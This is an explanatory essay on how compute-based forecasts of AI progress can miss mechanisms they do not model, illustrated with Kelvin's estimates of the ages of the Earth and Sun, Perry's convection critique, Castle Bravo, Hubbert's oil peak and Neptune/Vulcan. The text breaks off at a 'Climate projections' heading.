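# How forecasts of AI progress can allow for mechanisms they do not model

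## What is a physically grounded forecast, and what can it leave out?

A physically grounded forecast is calculated from measured quantities and an explicit model of what drives the outcome, rather than from opinion alone. Every step of the calculation can be correct and still leave the forecaster confident in a wrong answer. In the nineteenth century, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the Sun's lifetime by dividing the gravitational energy of a body with the Sun's mass and radius by the rate at which the Sun radiates. He got about 30 million years. The Sun is 4.6 billion years old (Bahcall, *How the Sun Shines*, 2000). It runs on nuclear energy, which Kelvin's calculation left out because no physicist of his day knew about it.

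Some of the most influential forecasts of artificial intelligence start from computing power, or "compute", and estimate when there will be enough of it for some level of AI capability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of methods for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see two strengths in these models: they use measurable quantities, such as transistors, arithmetic operations and dollars, and they require forecasters to state assumptions that others can challenge.

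### The arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so going from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> is an increase of two orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, each year since 2020.

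AI performance depends on algorithms as well as raw compute, because developers learn to do more with each operation. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which this factor is three, so a training job that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. It is the amount of raw compute that would have given the same performance with the reference year's methods.

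OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4 show how the two factors combine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives their estimated training compute as 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a roughly 10,000-fold increase. Four years of algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year multiplies that increase by about 80. GPT-4's effective compute was therefore nearly a million times GPT-2's, not counting improvements that developers made after the main training run.

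The forecast itself takes one line. Let *P* be present effective compute, *R* the effective compute that the capability requires, and *g* the factor by which effective compute grows each year. After *t* years there is *P* × *g<sup>t</sup>* of it. Setting that equal to *R* and taking logarithms gives

$$\text{years to wait} = \frac{\log(R/P)}{\log(g)}$$

The top of the fraction counts the orders of magnitude still missing and the bottom counts how many arrive each year.

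Suppose, for illustration, that some capability requires 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to today's algorithms. That is ten thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4, a gap of four orders of magnitude. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three trends: compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, investment by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take four years.

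Algorithmic progress is the least certain of the growth rates behind that figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars run from 1.1× to 300× a year, and gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The table below keeps the fivefold growth in training compute and varies only the algorithmic factor.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to gain a factor of 10,000 |
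|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 5.5× | 5.4 |
| 2× | 10× | 4.0 |
| 3× | 15× | 3.4 |
| 10× | 50× | 2.4 |
| 50× | 250× | 1.7 |
| 300× | 1,500× | 1.3 |

An input that is uncertain by a factor of almost 300 changes the answer by about four years, because the formula uses only its logarithm. Mistakes about *R* can change the answer by more, because at fifteenfold growth each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds ten months, and a forecaster may be unsure about many orders of magnitude. Estimates of the human brain's computation, the starting point of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors forecast, differ by that much depending on what one measures.

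The formula also treats the growth factor *g* as constant, but it can change. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A more careful forecaster lets *g* vary and adds up log(*g*) year by year until the sum reaches log(*R*/*P*).

### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the form

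The table covers only parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model whose form is assumed to be correct. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, including which processes the model contains. An example Bahcall uses to explain Kelvin's mistake shows the difference. A friend sees someone using a computer and concludes that it has been running for at most a few hours, because no battery would last longer.

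If the battery holds 60 watt-hours and the computer draws 15 watts, the limit is four hours. The friend is unsure of both figures and allows 50 to 70 watt-hours and 12 to 18 watts, which puts the limit between 2.8 and 5.8 hours. That range accounts for the uncertainty in the parameters. But the calculation leaves out that the computer is plugged into the wall, and it has already been on for three weeks.

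Forecasters usually use Monte Carlo simulation to work out how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output. They give each input a probability distribution, draw a value for each at random, run the calculation, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the answers is the forecast's uncertainty. For the computer, every answer falls between 2.8 and 5.8 hours. Ten thousand draws will estimate the average to within a minute, and a million will estimate it more precisely, but no draw can produce three weeks, because each one divides the battery's energy by the power the computer uses.

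In symbols, let *T* be the quantity to forecast and *M* a possible form of the model. The probability that the forecaster ought to report is

$$p(T) = \sum_{M} p(T \mid M)\, p(M)$$

and a Monte Carlo run on a single model estimates *p*(*T* | *M*) for that model only. Reporting the result as *p*(*T*) amounts to giving the model a probability of one. The notation in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007), a paper on models in biology, makes the condition visible: the distribution from which the simulation draws its parameters is a distribution "given model M". This is a common blind spot. Most techniques for analysing uncertainty concentrate on parameters, according to *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015).

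The friend could partly get around this by adding another random input, a switch that is "battery" in nine draws out of ten and "wall socket" in the tenth. The simulation would then cover that piece of structural uncertainty too. This works for any alternative the forecaster can describe, but only for those.

Structural error can also make the parameter estimates wrong. Suppose the friend learns that the computer has been on for at least ten hours but keeps the battery model. To make the model fit, the friend has to conclude that the battery is enormous. Climate modellers meet this problem when they tune their models against observations. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) proposes a "somewhat counterintuitive" remedy, which is to leave out of the tuning any observations that no parameter setting can reproduce, even after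 allowing for measurement error. The misfit is then evidence about the model's form. Forecasters of AI progress have less of this evidence because the observations that matter most are in the future.

The definition of effective compute used in AI forecasting includes an assumption like the battery one. Multiplying compute by a single efficiency gain assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. On a graph of performance against compute, the old and new algorithms would be parallel lines.

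In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the standard assumption that an innovation reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. They trained small language models of two designs, the transformer, which today's systems use, and the older LSTM network, at a range of sizes, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at an easy target and 29 times less at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach, so its advantage grew with scale. Most of the other innovations they tested fit the assumption, but those gains were small, less than tenfold in total. Two changes whose benefit varies with scale, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (counting in logarithms).

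The experiments were small, and the 88% depends on extrapolating them across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so the exact share is not very reliable. The difference between 7.9 and 29 was measured without extrapolation, however, and it matters for the formula. If training compute stops growing, the standard assumption is that algorithms still improve threefold a year, and the illustrative capability arrives in 8.4 years. But if all the measured progress came from using the same few algorithms at ever larger scale, progress stops when compute stops growing. Then *g* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the capability never arrives. The truth is presumably between these extremes, but a forecaster could not have learned from an error bar around the factor of three that the second was possible.

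### Three causes of failure

A physically grounded forecast can be wrong because of a wrong number, a wrong assumption that someone could have checked, or a process that nobody knew of at the time. Addressing one of these problems does little to address the others.

A wrong input value can be corrected without changing the structure of the model. If algorithmic progress is really tenfold a year and the forecaster entered threefold, the correct answer is in another row of the table. Better measurement fixes this kind of error. Until then, a wide enough interval and a Monte Carlo simulation give adequate protection.

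Neither helps with the parallel lines, because no value of the algorithmic factor makes the assumption true. It does help to write down the assumptions, find the ones that most affect the answer, and test those. Some forecasters already do the first of these. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts how long a task AI systems will be able to complete, and assumes that compute for experiments is the only input that drives algorithmic progress. The paper states that its model therefore rules out a runaway acceleration in which AI systems do the research themselves, and that its forecasts hold only until such an acceleration begins. Because the paper states this, a reader who doubts the assumption knows what evidence to look for.

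Kelvin could not have run such a test on his estimate of the Sun's age. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity by accident in 1896, and Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde did not announce that radium constantly gives off heat until 1903. A forecaster in the 1860s could not have measured the missing process or listed it as an assumption to check. A forecaster in that position can still reserve some probability for the model having the wrong form, and can take seriously any independent evidence that disagrees with its answer. Kelvin had such evidence, since many geologists and biologists thought the Sun must have shone for at least several hundred million years.

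An unmodelled mechanism is any process that affects the outcome but is missing from the model. It may belong under either of the last two headings, depending on what anyone could have found out at the date of the forecast. If the evidence existed and the forecaster overlooked it or assumed it away, the failure was checkable. Hindsight makes this harder to judge, because a mechanism looks obvious once it has a name. *Don't know, can't know* (2011), a paper on risk analysis, makes a related distinction between three levels of uncertainty inside a model (about events, parameters and the choice of model) and two outside it.

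Numbers can also be hard to separate from assumptions. *Theoretical grounds for the propagation of uncertainties in Monte Carlo particle transport* (2014) points out that the input tables for particle physics simulations often come from theoretical calculations, so a doubtful number may result from a doubtful model. Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress have the same problem. The Epoch AI essay acknowledges that one of its author's estimates assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which is "clearly false". One critic estimates that the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower.

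### How much of the forecast is physics?

Some parts of a forecast can be more physically grounded than others. Hardware limits are the most firmly grounded. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, it can perform at most about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a hundred days, so a forecast that requires more from it in that time is wrong.

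Investment growth is just as measurable, but it depends on companies' spending decisions, which can change. Algorithmic progress is estimated statistically from patchy data.

Forecasters then get from compute to performance using scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They also call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", and say that they may fail at scales nobody has tried. The laws predict a technical measure of error, so forecasting what an AI system will be able to do takes a further assumption about how that measure relates to ability. Sarma and colleagues observe that nobody has demonstrated this link in forecasts that base the compute requirement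 on the human brain.

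## Why was Kelvin's age of the Earth too low?

In 1862 Kelvin estimated that the Earth was about 100 million years old, and he later cut this to little more than 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's mistake was to assume that the planet's interior is rigid. John Perry, an engineer who had once been his assistant, pointed this out in print in 1895, a year before Becquerel discovered radioactivity. The error is usually explained by Kelvin's not knowing about radioactivity. That explanation is wrong for the Earth, though something similar is true of his estimate of the Sun's age.

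### The calculation of 1862

Rock gets hotter with depth, and heat flows from hot places to cold ones, so the Earth must be losing heat through its surface. Kelvin assumed that the planet was once solid rock at its melting temperature throughout, and that its surface then cooled quickly and stayed cool. He also assumed that heat then moved outwards only by conduction, passing through rock that did not itself move. In such a body, the cooled outer layer slowly thickens, and as it does, the temperature rises more gradually with depth. Kelvin could therefore use temperatures measured at different depths in a mine to calculate when the cooling began.

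Joseph Fourier had published the mathematics in 1822. Let *T* be the temperature at depth *x* after time *t*, measured from the temperature of the surface. It obeys the diffusion equation

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \kappa\,\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2}$$

where the thermal diffusivity κ says how fast a change of temperature spreads through the material. If the rock starts out hotter than the surface by Δ*T* everywhere, the solution is

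$$T(x,t) = \Delta T\;\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{x}{2\sqrt{\kappa t}}\right)$$

The error function, erf, is zero at the surface and climbs towards one deep inside. Its slope at zero is 2/√π, which gives the temperature gradient *G* at the surface. Solving for *t* then gives the age:

$$G = \frac{\Delta T}{\sqrt{\pi\kappa t}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\Delta T^2}{\pi\kappa G^2}$$

Kelvin took all three inputs from observation or experiment, and gave them in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), written as William Thomson before he became Lord Kelvin. For Δ*T* he used 7,000 °F (3,900 °C), close to the usual figure for melting rock. For *G* he used a rise of 1 °F for every 50 feet of depth, or about 36 °C per kilometre. His diffusivity was 400 square feet a year, or 1.18 × 10<sup>−6</sup> square metres a second. Dividing 7,000 °F by the gradient gives 350,000 feet, and squaring that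 and dividing by 400π gives 97.5 million years, close to the 98 million Kelvin printed.

He did not pretend that this was exact. Observers had reported gradients from 1/110 to 1/15 of a degree Fahrenheit per foot, and because the formula squares the gradient, these extremes alone would put the age anywhere from 9 million to 470 million years. Nobody knew how great heat affects the properties of rock, either. Kelvin said that one must allow "very wide limits" and settled on 20 to 400 million years. (Modern accounts often give the lower end as 24 million.)

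### Better measurements, worse answers

Over the next three decades, Kelvin's range narrowed and moved further from the true age. In the laboratory of the American geologist Clarence King, Carl Barus measured the melting point of diabase, a rock much like basalt, and found that it was thoroughly liquid at 1,300 °C. Kelvin's figure of 3,900 °C was therefore about three times too high. Kelvin explained in an 1895 letter, *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, that he had chosen it partly because he was anxious not to make the Earth too young. With the new temperature and no other change, his formula gives only about 10 million years. Pressure raises the melting point at depth, which raises the estimate, and King, who allowed for this, arrived at 24 million. Kelvin's own revised calculation was close to King's. Braterman, in *The Age of the Earth*, quotes his final range as 20 to 40 million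 years, "and probably much nearer 20 than 40".

Barus's measurement was an improvement, but it moved the estimate further from the true age. In *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007), the geophysicists England, Molnar and Richter found that Kelvin's method still gives between 24 and 96 million years with the best modern values for every input. Getting 4.5 billion years by changing only the starting temperature would require rock at about 26,000 °C, several times hotter than the surface of the Sun. Changing only the gradient would require an average of 5 °C per kilometre, and the lowest figure Kelvin had was about 17.

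If Kelvin had run a Monte Carlo simulation over realistic ranges for his three inputs, the distribution would have put almost no probability near the Earth's true age, because all the uncertainty that mattered was about the form of his model.

### Perry's calculation

In Kelvin's model, the surface gradient falls because the cooled layer thickens, while almost all of the planet's heat stays trapped below it. By the time the gradient has dropped to 36 °C per kilometre, the model Earth has lost only about 3% of its initial heat.

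Perry asked what would happen if heat moved more easily in the deep interior than near the surface. England and colleagues consider convection the most important way for this to happen. Hot material rises and cooler material sinks, carrying heat with them. The cooled layer at the surface then stops thickening, and the whole interior supplies heat to its underside.

A simplified version takes a few lines. Let the lid have thickness *L* and let the interior be perfectly mixed, so that it is hotter than the surface by the same Δ*T* throughout. The gradient across the lid is Δ*T*/*L*. Heat escapes through the area of a sphere of radius *R* and comes out of its volume. If *C* is the heat capacity of a cubic metre of rock, the conductivity is κ*C*, and the balance is

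$$\tfrac{4}{3}\pi R^3\, C\,\frac{d(\Delta T)}{dt} = -\,4\pi R^2\,\kappa C\,\frac{\Delta T}{L}$$

Cancelling the common factors leaves

$$\frac{d(\Delta T)}{dt} = -\frac{3\kappa}{RL}\,\Delta T$$

The interior therefore cools exponentially, with a time constant of *RL*/(3κ). This is about 2.9 billion years for a lid thickness *L* of 50 kilometres, the Earth's radius *R* of 6,371 kilometres and Kelvin's value for the diffusivity κ. The gradient starts at 78 °C per kilometre (3,900 °C over 50 kilometres) and falls to 36 °C per kilometre after 2.9 × ln(78/36) ≈ 2.2 billion years.

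The two models give these surface gradients, in °C per kilometre:

| Age of the Earth (million years) | Rigid interior (Kelvin) | 50 km lid over a mixed interior (Perry) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 75 |
| 500 | 16 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 55 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 39 |
| 3,000 | 7 | 27 |
| 4,500 | 5 | 16 |

From the same temperature measurement, Kelvin's model gives an age of 100 million years and the simplified version of Perry's gives more than 2 billion, although both assume the same rock, starting temperature and physics of conduction. The simplified version ignores the time the lid takes to form (about 20 million years by Kelvin's formula) and treats the interior as better mixed than it can be. Even so, its result is close to Perry's own, which England and colleagues give as any age up to 2 or 3 billion years for a lid of that thickness. Perry also tried a less extreme case, in which the deep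 interior is solid but transfers heat unusually well, and again found that an age of several billion years was possible. Full calculations of convection inside the Earth, which became possible only with computers, support his conclusion.

### Why radioactivity does not explain the error

Radioactivity still got the credit for refuting Kelvin's estimate. After Curie and Laborde announced in 1903 that radium gives off heat, several physicists argued that this heat overturned Kelvin's limit. Ernest Rutherford lectured on the subject in 1904 with Kelvin in the audience, and later liked to recall that he had avoided embarrassment by remarking that Kelvin had set the limit "provided no new source of heat was discovered". Even a careful history, Burchfield's *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (1975), says that radioactivity "destroyed the basis for Kelvin's calculations".

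Adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation barely changes his answer. Radioactive decay inside the Earth gives off about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, roughly half of all the heat that now leaves the planet. But this heat comes from the whole mantle, the 2,900-kilometre-thick layer of rock between the crust and the core. In a rigid Earth, conduction can bring heat to the surface from only the outer 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years, and that shell holds about 5% of the mantle's volume. If the radioactive elements were evenly spread, about 10<sup>12</sup> watts would get out, a fortieth of the total flow. Cooling would still have to account for the other 97.5% of the temperature gradient, so Kelvin's estimate would rise by about 5%, from 100 million years to 105 million.

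Radioactive elements are not evenly spread. England, Molnar and Richter found in a companion paper, *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007), that the known distribution of radioactivity does not overturn Kelvin's result either.

Radioactive heat matters in a convecting Earth because the moving rock can carry it up to the lid from any depth. But adding convection alone to Kelvin's model allows an age of billions of years, while adding radioactivity alone leaves the age near 100 million. Radioactivity is a large source of heat that Kelvin could not have known about, but its absence from his model explains little of his error.

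### The Sun, and a reservation that changed nothing

The familiar explanation, that Kelvin did not know about nuclear fusion, is correct for the Sun. He settled on gravity as its source of energy because no chemical reaction comes close to supplying enough. Dividing the gravitational energy by the Sun's output gives about 30 million years, but in 1862 he allowed up to 100 million because a Sun that is denser towards its centre would have released more energy as it formed. Hydrogen fusion supplies far more energy than gravity could.

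In a popular magazine article of 1862, Kelvin allowed that the Sun might have an unknown source of energy. He wrote that people could not count on sunlight for many more millions of years unless "sources now unknown to us" lay ready in "the great storehouse of creation" (quoted in Braterman). But this reservation did not affect his numbers. In the same article, he called it almost certain that the Sun had not shone for 500 million years. That limit depended on there being no unknown source, so he could not be almost certain of it if he took the possibility of one seriously.

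Kelvin's paper on the Earth has a similar reservation. He conceded that some slow chemical combination deep underground might be producing the heat, which he called "extremely improbable" though not absolutely impossible. He preferred the "less hypothetical view" that the Earth is a warm, chemically inert body growing cold. Both reservations are about the source of heat, but the assumption that made his estimate of the Earth's age too low was about how heat moves.

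Kelvin was also reassured that his estimates for the Earth and the Sun agreed. So was King, who wrote in 1893 that 24 million years for the Earth fitted well with the 15 or 20 million that physicists then gave the Sun. He thought this "concordance" put the burden of proof on anyone who argued for a longer time. Kelvin quoted the passage with approval in his 1895 letter.

The agreement between Kelvin's ages for the Sun and the Earth was only partly an accident. The two errors were unrelated, since he didn't know what fuelled the Sun and he wrongly treated the Earth's interior as rigid. But in both calculations he started from a measurement of the heat escaping and had to infer how large a store of heat it could draw on. Anything he left out of the store, or wrongly took to be out of reach, made the age too low. Two such calculations can easily be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement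 was much weaker evidence than it looked.

### Why Kelvin believed in a rigid Earth

Kelvin had considered convection. In his 1862 paper, he discussed how a molten Earth would have cooled and said that conduction is so slow that convection currents would determine the temperature throughout any continuous liquid. He left convection out of the Earth's later history because he thought he could show that the planet had frozen solid before its surface cooled.

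Kelvin argued that a thin shell over a liquid interior, as most geologists imagined the Earth, could not last. Part of his case came from experiments by the chemist Gustav Bischof, in which melted granite, slate and trachyte (a volcanic rock) all shrank by about 20% when they solidified. Solid rock would then be denser than the melt and would sink in it. If a crust 50 or 100 feet thick formed over a molten globe, Kelvin argued, it would crack and sink within minutes, and the pieces would pile up from the bottom until they made a solid framework.

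The other part came from the tides. The Moon pulls on the Earth's rock as well as on the sea. If the interior were liquid, the ground would rise and fall with the water, and people on the shore would see a much smaller tide than they do. Kelvin concluded that the Earth as a whole is more rigid than a globe of glass, and probably more rigid than one of steel. He was largely right, since at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle are as rigid as steel under forces that rise and fall twice a day, as the tidal pull does.

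Kelvin examined other assumptions besides rigidity, and few forecasters today are as thorough. He worked out that the curvature of the Earth, which his formula ignores, would make hardly any difference for a billion years. He answered the objection that nothing could chill the whole surface at once by pointing out that people can walk on lava within weeks. The French mathematician Poisson had suggested that the Solar System once passed through a hotter region of space and that the ground is still warm from it. Kelvin calculated how hot that region must have been and concluded that human history would have recorded a recent passage, while the heat of one more than 20,000 years ago would have killed all plants and animals.

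Perry answered that the tides show how rigid the Earth is over hours, whereas its age concerns a thousand million years. A material can be rigid over hours and still flow over that much time. He pointed out that passages in old mines slowly close up and that strata wrinkle and fold. "I know that solid rock is not like cobbler's wax," he wrote, but the time was long and the forces great. The mention of wax was pointed, because Kelvin had a favourite demonstration in which he floated corks on water, covered them with a layer of shoemaker's wax and laid bullets on top. After a year the corks had come up through the wax and the bullets had sunk through it. Kelvin used this to explain how the ether, the medium that physicists then thought light needed, could be stiff enough to carry light waves and still let the planets through, but he did not apply it to the mantle.

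Of the three causes of failure, the one that applies to Kelvin's estimate is a wrong assumption that someone could have checked, though only indirectly, because nobody in 1895 could observe rock flowing hundreds of kilometres down. Perry replaced the assumption, repeated the calculation and showed that the answer changed more than twentyfold. This did not prove that the interior convects, but it showed that Kelvin's figure depended on a belief about slow flow for which he had no evidence, since all his evidence was about quick flexing.

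### Why Perry made so little difference

Perry worked out his objection in 1894 and tried to persuade Kelvin privately, by letter and in person. When that failed, he published it in *Nature*.

Kelvin replied to Perry's suggestion that rock might conduct heat better when it is hot, but not to his argument about a fluid interior. In one version of his argument, Perry had multiplied Kelvin's age for the Earth by 1,300. Kelvin looked for data, and new measurements by Robert Weber showed practically no such effect in basalt or marble and the opposite effect in rock salt, anhydrite and quartz. Kelvin's own tests on slate and sandstone agreed with these results. He also found that Perry's mathematics overstated the effect. Perry had already published a more general solution in *On the Age of the Earth* (1895), which reduced the multiple from 441 to 131 in one example.

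These points were fair, but they reduced an objection about the form of the model to a question about one number, the conductivity of hot rock. Once Kelvin had measured it, he treated the matter as more or less closed, even though convection does not require hot rock to conduct better than cold rock.

Wilson (2007), a historian of geology, judges Kelvin much more harshly. In Wilson's account, Kelvin wanted a short timescale because he believed in a created universe and opposed Darwin's theory of natural selection. He therefore assumed a rigid interior to exclude its heat from the calculation, and his fame stopped anyone from examining the assumption until Perry did. The effect of his fame is plausible, because such an important assumption went unchallenged for thirty-two years even though the physics was not difficult. It is harder to accept that the assumption was arbitrary, because Kelvin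 argued for it from Bischof's furnace and from the tides, though he may also have had religious motives.

England and colleagues attribute the neglect of Perry's argument to several causes. Perry revered Kelvin, did not want a public quarrel and moved on to other work. Biologists were glad to hear that Kelvin might be wrong but admitted that they could not follow the argument. Many geologists concluded that physicists should keep their simple models away from the Earth, which was nearly the opposite of Perry's point, since his model was as simple as Kelvin's. Then the discovery of radioactivity provided a more appealing explanation, and people stopped looking for the mistake. The neglect also made continental drift harder to defend. Continents can move because apparently solid rock convects, and for half a century geologists who believed in drift had to argue, against much scepticism, that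 the solid Earth can flow.

### The geologists' evidence, and what Kelvin got right

Geologists had their own evidence. In 1859, Charles Darwin calculated that the Weald, an eroded region of southern England, was 300 million years old. According to James's *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846-1862*, Kelvin challenged this figure in particular in 1862. Others divided the total thickness of sedimentary rock by the rate at which sediment settles, which tended to give 100 million years or more. These estimates were still far too low because much of the rock record has eroded away or never formed.

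This evidence conflicted with Kelvin's later figure of 24 million years but hardly with his first. In *Geological Time*, the geologist Archibald Geikie wrote that his colleagues had mostly been willing to accept a limit of 100 million years, but that physicists had then kept reducing it "by successive slices". Geikie (1902) still argued that not much less than 100 million years had passed since the earliest life. Kelvin could therefore have learned from the rocks that 24 million years was too low, but not that the Earth was 4.5 billion years old. England and colleagues observe that the geologists' own estimates were often less accurate than his.

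Earlier in the century, the geologists had been the ones in error. Many followed James Hutton and Charles Lyell in treating the Earth as a system that had gone on much as it is now for an indefinite time. When Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay in 1867 whether geological history might have lasted ten billion years, Ramsay said yes and could suggest no limit. Lyell had proposed that chemical reactions heat the interior and that electric currents driven by the heat then undo the reactions, so that the cycle never ends. Kelvin rightly compared this to a clock that winds itself, and geologists came to accept that the Earth has a finite age that they should calculate. Burchfield thinks that Kelvin pushed them to accept too short a time, but also that his influence did much to make geology a quantitative science.

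Kelvin had another argument against unlimited time that has lasted better than his estimate. In 1865 he calculated that the heat the Earth loses in a year would warm an equal volume of rock by well under a millionth of a degree. Over 20 billion years that comes to 10,000 °C or more, hotter than he thought the Earth could ever have been, so the Earth cannot have been losing heat at the present rate for that long. The argument assumes that nothing replaces the heat, but it does not depend on how heat moves inside the planet, and the limit it sets is well above the true age. That limit was enough to rule out Lyell's endless cycle, but to reach his estimate of 100 million years, Kelvin also had to assume that the Earth's interior was rigid.

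## How often do well-founded scientific estimates fail, and why?

People remember Kelvin's estimate because it was wrong, so it cannot show how often careful calculations fail. The four cases below include both successes and failures, and some of the calculations succeeded even though they left something out. Estimating the failure rate requires studies that counted errors across thousands of estimates. In those studies, intervals that should have contained the right answer 95% of the time missed it about one-sixth to one-half of the time, depending on the field.

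### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

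The fuel in Bravo was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen (deuterium). A neutron that hits a lithium-6 nucleus splits it into helium and tritium. The tritium then fuses with deuterium, which releases energy and another neutron. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. This is roughly true for slow neutrons, but a neutron with more than about 2.5 million electronvolts of energy can make tritium from lithium-7 too. Fusion of deuterium with tritium produces neutrons of 14 million electronvolts, so the lithium-7 also acted as fuel.

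Someone could have checked this wrong assumption, because physicists in 1954 could already make neutrons of that energy in the laboratory and fire them at lithium-7. Measuring the other inputs more precisely would not have helped.

### Hubbert's oil forecast

Hubbert (1956), a geologist at Shell, forecast in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* when American oil production would peak. He drew a curve of yearly production that rises, peaks once and falls back to zero. The area under the curve is all the oil the country will ever produce. Once that total is fixed and the curve has to match production so far, forecasters have little choice about where to put the peak.

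Hubbert calculated that production would peak in 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels. *Refining peak oil rosy scenario part 2* (2010) quotes the passage in which he added 50 billion barrels, which he compared to eight East Texas oil fields, and found that this delayed the peak only until about 1970. The delay is short because on a symmetrical curve only half of the extra oil is produced before the peak. That half, 25 billion barrels, would last about eight years at 3 billion barrels a year, or less if production climbs faster in the meantime.

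American production peaked in November 1970. The year's output was 3.5 billion barrels, against the 3 billion Hubbert had forecast, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Writers disagree about how much credit he deserves for the date. Deming, in the *AAPG Bulletin* in 2023, treats 1965 as the prediction and the larger total as an allowance for error. According to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, however, Hubbert added the 50 billion barrels because he thought the first total was too low. Either way, he was at most five years off, and any error that large came from using the wrong total.

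The later miss came after oil companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil trapped in shale and other rock. In 2018 American production passed its 1970 record. The forecast would have missed this whatever total it used, because a curve with a single peak cannot fall for decades and then rise above its old maximum.

Hubbert knew that better recovery techniques could add to reserves. A critic in 1956 could have objected that the total depends on technology and so should not be fixed, but could not have measured how much oil a combination of techniques would release half a century later. The forecast belongs mainly with those that rested on checkable assumptions, but checking would have shown only that the later part of the curve was unreliable.

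### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from the pull of the Sun and the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that an unseen planet was responsible and calculated its position. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune from the Berlin observatory, within one degree of Le Verrier's position. Both men had calculated that the planet was more than 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The true figure is 30, but the error barely affected the direction they predicted.

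Le Verrier then tried the same inference on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves round, and in 1859 he found that it moves about 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the modern figure is 43.) He proposed that one or more unseen bodies circled inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades for this planet, which they called Vulcan, and it does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, turns an orbit by an extra angle on each circuit:

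$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)}$$

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the orbit's longest diameter and *e* its eccentricity. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century.

In both cases the original calculation left out something nobody knew of. The mismatch with observation was good evidence that the model was incomplete, but it didn't show whether the missing thing was a planet or a law of physics. Le Verrier's success with Neptune made it more convincing when he wrongly explained Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet.

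The second error was small. At 43 arcseconds a century, Mercury's orbit takes more than 8,000 years to turn one degree further than Newton's theory predicts. Almost every forecast anyone wanted to make about the planets was still right, even though the theory lacked a fundamental piece of physics.

### Climate projections

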